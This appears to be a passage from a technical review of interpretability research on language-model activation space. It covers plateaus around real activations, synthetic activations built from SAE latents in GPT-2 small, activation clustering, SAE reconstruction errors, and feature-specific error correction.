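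The barriers appear only over several layers. A single layer treated real and artificial pairs similarly, which fits Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that plateaus build up gradually. Finlayson and colleagues also saw signs of correction in the lengths of the vectors. Real activations usually grow as they pass through the model, while artificial ones shrink in many layers. After more layers, the artificial ones begin to grow at a rate similar to that of real ones, as if the model had moved them to a more normal part of the space.

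The basins are not necessarily the same as stable regions, because the researchers measured changes after a few layers rather than at the end of the model. The test also doesn't show that basins follow meaning, because it used activations from random positions in random documents, and most such pairs differ in both token and topic. The researchers expect a more complicated geometry for very similar activations, such as those from the same token in slightly different contexts. Comparing these could separate the effect of meaning from that of the token.

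### Regions based on where activations cluster

Researchers can also define regions by where real activations cluster, without looking at the output. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B in *From Directions to Regions*. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 overlapping clouds to 100 million activations from each chosen layer. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions in which activations vary around it.

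Some clouds were narrow and contained mostly one token, such as "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as films or emotions. The researchers classified the clouds using a language model whose labels they had checked against graduate students' labels. As they increased the number of clouds, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's remained broad even at 32,000. Of 670 clouds, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

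So whether activations cluster by token or by meaning depends on the model. It may also depend on the layer, since Shafran and colleagues studied activations about one third and two thirds of the way through each model, where more layers have added information from context than after the first layer. Therefore, the strong effect of the last token in Qwen2-0.5B may not hold for other models or for later layers.

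However, these clusters can't substitute for stable regions, because two distant clusters could lead to the same prediction, and the output could change sharply within a single cluster. For example, "National" might come before "Park" in one context and "Guard" in another, so one narrow cluster could contain activations with very different outputs.

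## Can SAE latents be recombined into activations that the model treats as real?

Giglemiani and colleagues did not find a way of combining SAE latents that passed both of their tests. When they moved a real activation towards a carefully built synthetic one, GPT-2 small's output jumped at about the same point as when they moved it towards another real activation. But the synthetic activations lacked the pronounced plateaus found around real ones. The first result also depends on how the team measured the path, and most of the careful method's advantage disappears when they control for distance.

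### Three ways to build an activation

The hypothesis being tested is that an activation is a "bag of SAE latents", a list of latents and their strengths in which any latent can be combined with any other.

Giglemiani and colleagues kept Heimersheim's set-up, patching at the last token just before the second layer. They used an SAE from a set trained by Joseph Bloom. According to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each SAE in the set has about 25,000 latents and was trained on OpenWebText. Giglemiani's team also drew its prompts from OpenWebText.

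All three recipes encode a real activation and keep the strengths of its active latents, but assign those strengths to other latents. The simplest recipe picks the new latents at random. The second replaces each latent with one of the ten closest to it in sparsity, meaning how rarely a latent is active.

The third recipe, which the team calls "structured", also copies some of the geometry. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The recipe takes the 100 latents closest in sparsity to the original's strongest latent and replaces that latent with the one whose cosine similarity to it is nearest 0.42, the average similarity between two real activations when measured from the SAE's fixed offset. It then replaces each remaining latent with one that has the same similarity to the new strongest latent as the original had to the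 old one.

### Moving towards a synthetic activation

In the first test, the team started from a real activation A and moved it in a straight line towards a target:

A + 0.5 × n × D.

Here D is a vector of length 1 that points from A to the target, and n goes from 0 to 100. The team made 1,000 such runs for each type of target and recorded the blowup step, where the output changes fastest.

On average, the blowup came at step 41.1 for real targets, 43.5 for structured ones, 49.6 for sparsity-matched ones and 52.5 for random activations. Each step is 0.5 units long, so the blowup for real targets came after about 20 units. Two real activations are typically about 40 units apart, so this is roughly halfway between them.

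The team compared the distributions of blowup steps using the KS statistic, which here is the largest gap at any step between the shares of runs that had already blown up. The gap from real activations was 0.45 for random activations, 0.28 for sparsity-matched ones and 0.11 for structured ones. With 1,000 runs on each side, chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.06, so even the structured activations differ measurably from real ones.

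The ranking below the structured activations depends on the measure. The team also recorded where each curve first bends away from its initial straight line. By that measure, the structured activations were still the closest to real ones, at 0.11, but the sparsity-matched activations were further from real ones than random activations were, at 0.40 against 0.22.

### Starting from a synthetic activation

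In the second test, the team looked for plateaus. They started from each type of activation, always moved towards a random activation, and recorded the step at which the output had changed by 20 units. A later step means the area around the starting activation is flatter.

Real activations had clearly flatter surroundings than any other type. The surroundings of structured activations were similar to those of random ones, and sparsity-matched activations had the steepest. A synthetic activation that is a good target can therefore still be a poor starting point.

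This is a serious failure for the bag hypothesis. An activation moved toward a target stays partly real until it reaches the target, whereas the plateau test starts from the synthetic activation. The barrier tests by Finlayson and colleagues did not include activations built from latents, so they can't show whether newer models would respond the same way.

### What happens when distance is held constant

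A more distant target tends to cause a later blowup because it takes more steps to get halfway there. The structured recipe has an advantage here because its 0.42 rule helps put the target at a realistic distance. The rule makes the new strongest latent about as similar to the old one as two real activations are to each other.

The team therefore repeated the test with relative steps, each covering 1% of the way to the target. The table shows both versions. Its last column is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing the average distance travelled before the blowup by the average share of the path. It gives about 40 units for real and random activations, in agreement with the distance that the team reports. (The fixed-step figures differ slightly from those above because the paper gives two sets of results.)

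| Target | Mean blowup, fixed steps | KS, fixed steps | Mean blowup, relative steps | KS, relative steps | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 | 40 |
| Random activation | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 | 40 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 | 46 |
| Sparsity-matched latents | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 | 44 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 | 39 |
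| Structured, without the 0.42 rule | 50.2 | 0.31 | 54.5 | 0.17 | 46 |

With relative steps, the structured activations lose most of their lead over the sparsity-matched ones, and randomly picked latents do slightly better than both. This contradicts the appendix text, where Giglemiani and colleagues write that both of the more careful recipes outperform random latents in this version of the test. The HTML and PDF versions of the paper contain the same numbers. A single misprint is unlikely to explain the contradiction, because the random-latent runs are also closer to the real ones in both average and spread. Their standard deviation is 8.7 steps, compared with 7.4 for real targets and 11.3 for both of the other recipes.

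The values 0.17, 0.19 and 0.22 are too close to rank confidently, since the two sets of fixed-step results for sparsity-matched latents differ by 0.03. But the table doesn't support the claim that matching sparsity and angles makes a target more realistic, beyond putting it at the right distance. The best evidence for that claim is the measure based on the first bend in the curve, where structured activations score 0.17 and sparsity-matched ones 0.37 even with relative steps. The team does not report this measure for random latents, so we can't tell from it whether the structured recipe beats the simplest one.

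The broader conclusion, that a bag of latents is not enough to match real activations, is better supported. Every recipe comes much closer to real activations than random activations do, so SAE directions carry some information about how the model computes. But no recipe matches real activations, and the gap is larger in the plateau test. The paper has not established which kind of structure is missing.

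### The right latents in the wrong combinations

The synthetic activations might fail because the SAE is inaccurate, in which case even the correct latents would produce a poor copy. To check this, the team used the SAE to encode and decode real activations without changing any latents.

These reconstructions behaved almost like the originals. As targets, they had plateaus around them and a KS statistic of 0.02 with fixed steps and 0.11 with relative steps. The team concluded that reconstruction error contributes very little. That is reasonable for the plateaus, but 0.11 is not negligible compared with the synthetic activations' 0.17 to 0.27, so the SAE's errors may explain some of the remaining gap in the first test. Most of the failure still seems to come from which latents the recipes combine.

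The structure of real activations suggests why the choice is so delicate. Those that the SAE reconstructs well have about 21 active latents on average. The strongest accounts for about 49% of the total strength (measured as a vector length), and the second strongest for only about 10%. Replacing the strongest latent therefore changes a large part of the activation, and the other twenty or so latents have to fit the replacement.

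One possible interpretation is that the synthetic activations don't correspond to any actual token. After a single layer, an activation probably still depends mostly on its own token, and GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens. If the strongest latent stands for one word while the weaker ones describe the spelling, grammar and typical context of several others, that mixture would never have occurred in training, so the model would not have learned to be robust to it. The latents could still be correct even if some combinations of them never occur in real activations.

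Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, adding a steering vector to a model's activations almost always gives a vector that no prompt could produce. Presumably no prompt could produce an SAE reconstruction exactly either, so plateaus can't depend on exact reachability. Being close to a real activation may be enough. A direct test would measure how far each synthetic activation is from the nearest real one and check whether the closer ones have flatter surroundings.

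In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn to generate realistic activations without a list of latents. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples step by step, on a billion activations from the middle layers of Llama models. They compared its samples with real activations using the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For the smaller Llama model, their best version scored 0.53, while an SAE's reconstructions of real activations scored 1.99 and two sets of real activations compared with each other scored 0.22.

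The diffusion model could also repair activations. Pushing an activation along a latent's direction can make a model write repetitive nonsense. Luo and colleagues added noise to the altered activation and had the diffusion model remove it, which made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept. This supports the view that adding latents can move an activation outside the region that real ones occupy, even if the latents' directions are meaningful. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the generated or repaired activations have plateaus.

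The successful reconstructions are hardly better than low reconstruction error as evidence that the SAE found the model's own features. The failed recombinations don't show that the latents are wrong, because the model's true features might not combine freely either.

### Which latents occur together

None of the recipes accounts for which latents tend to be active together. Giglemiani and colleagues listed this as future work, and it is an obvious candidate for the missing structure. A recipe that matches only angles could combine two latents that never occur together in real text.

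In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke found latents in GPT-2 small that occur together in clusters, each covering an interpretable part of activation space. Most of the latents could still be understood on their own. The clusters were smaller and rarer in SAEs with more latents, so they may explain less of the failure in an SAE with 25,000 latents.

More recent work suggests that which latents are active depends heavily on context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun. If latents worked like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The trends were broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27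 billion parameters.

These counts can overstate the losses because Bolik and colleagues treated each latent as either on or off, so a weak latent that dropped just below its threshold counted as much as a strong one that disappeared. In the middle layers of their main model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network. At the noun, about 80% of these had fallen close to zero, and few were strongly suppressed. In a toy model with known features, wide enough SAEs combined latents as expected, so the problem is not inherent in the method.

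In the GPT-2 experiments, matching pairs of latents that often occur together might therefore not be enough. If adding one property changes which latents represent another, building a realistic activation would require choosing all the latents together. Conversely, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that changing a single SAE latent generally affects many concepts, even when the training data contained all combinations of concepts equally often.

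### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

The good results for reconstructions seem to conflict with an earlier finding. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's activations with their SAE reconstructions and found that the model's predictions changed much more than when he replaced them with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The SAE's errors were small, but they appeared to lie in directions that are especially harmful to the model's predictions.

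Gurnee measured how much replacing an activation with its reconstruction degrades the model's predictions. Giglemiani and colleagues mainly measured when the output jumps as an activation is moved toward the reconstruction of a different one. A reconstruction could therefore shift the predictions noticeably and still cause the jump at almost the same step as the original would.

Gurnee's random points were also too weak a baseline, because he drew them without regard to the shape of activation space. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two random activations as the baseline, which made the errors look normal, though the result varied between layers. The errors do have some structure, however. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that about half of the error vector can be linearly predicted from the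 activation, and that larger SAEs mostly perform poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

The new baseline also casts doubt on the first test of synthetic activations. The direction from A to a target T is T − A, so moving along it removes A as well as adding T. Lee and Heimersheim found that such directions change the output more than directions that don't remove A. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, real and random activations had almost the same effect. This is why Heimersheim has doubts about his July 2024 result, and the paths in the LASR experiments have the same problem.

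The relative-step test provides a partial answer. At step 50 it has removed half of A whatever the target is, yet the gap between real and random targets is larger than with fixed steps, so removing A can't explain the gap by itself. Removing A may still be necessary for the effect, if a real target matters only when it replaces the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim also worked at a later layer and averaged changes in KL divergence, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

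### Are single latents special to the model?

A later experiment avoids this problem by testing latents as directions instead of building whole activations from them. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a model is more sensitive to a feature's own direction than to a mixture of two features, as error correction theory predicts.

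They rotated an activation towards one direction until the output had changed by a set amount, and did the same for a second direction and for mixtures of the two. They rescaled the results so that each direction alone reached the threshold at a distance of 1. Then they fitted the curve

|x|^p + |y|^p = 1,

where x and y are the amounts of movement along the two directions. If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture works as well as either direction alone. If p is higher, the curve bulges outwards, and an even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far. That is about 5% further for p = 2.3 and 41% further if p is infinite.

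An exponent of 2 would be a problem for superposition, because the model could then be specially sensitive to only as many directions as the space has dimensions.

Contrastive directions, which are average differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", had the highest exponents. Their median was 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B, and the exponent also stayed above 2 in five other models. The median was 2.19 for SAE latents, 2.02 for random directions, and 1.97 for the directions along which activations vary most. Averaged differences between unrelated real activations also had a median of 2.02, so the higher values do not simply reflect the overall shape of activation space.

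SAE latents therefore seem somewhat special to the model, but the effect is small. By the formula above, an even mixture of two latents has to go only about 3% further than either latent alone. One reason could be that the latents point only roughly along the features the model uses. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 for the true features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The toy network is too different from a language model for these figures to show how far the latents are from the model's features.

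The evidence on latents is also narrow, since it comes from the 33 most active latents of one SAE in Gemma-2-9B. A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.
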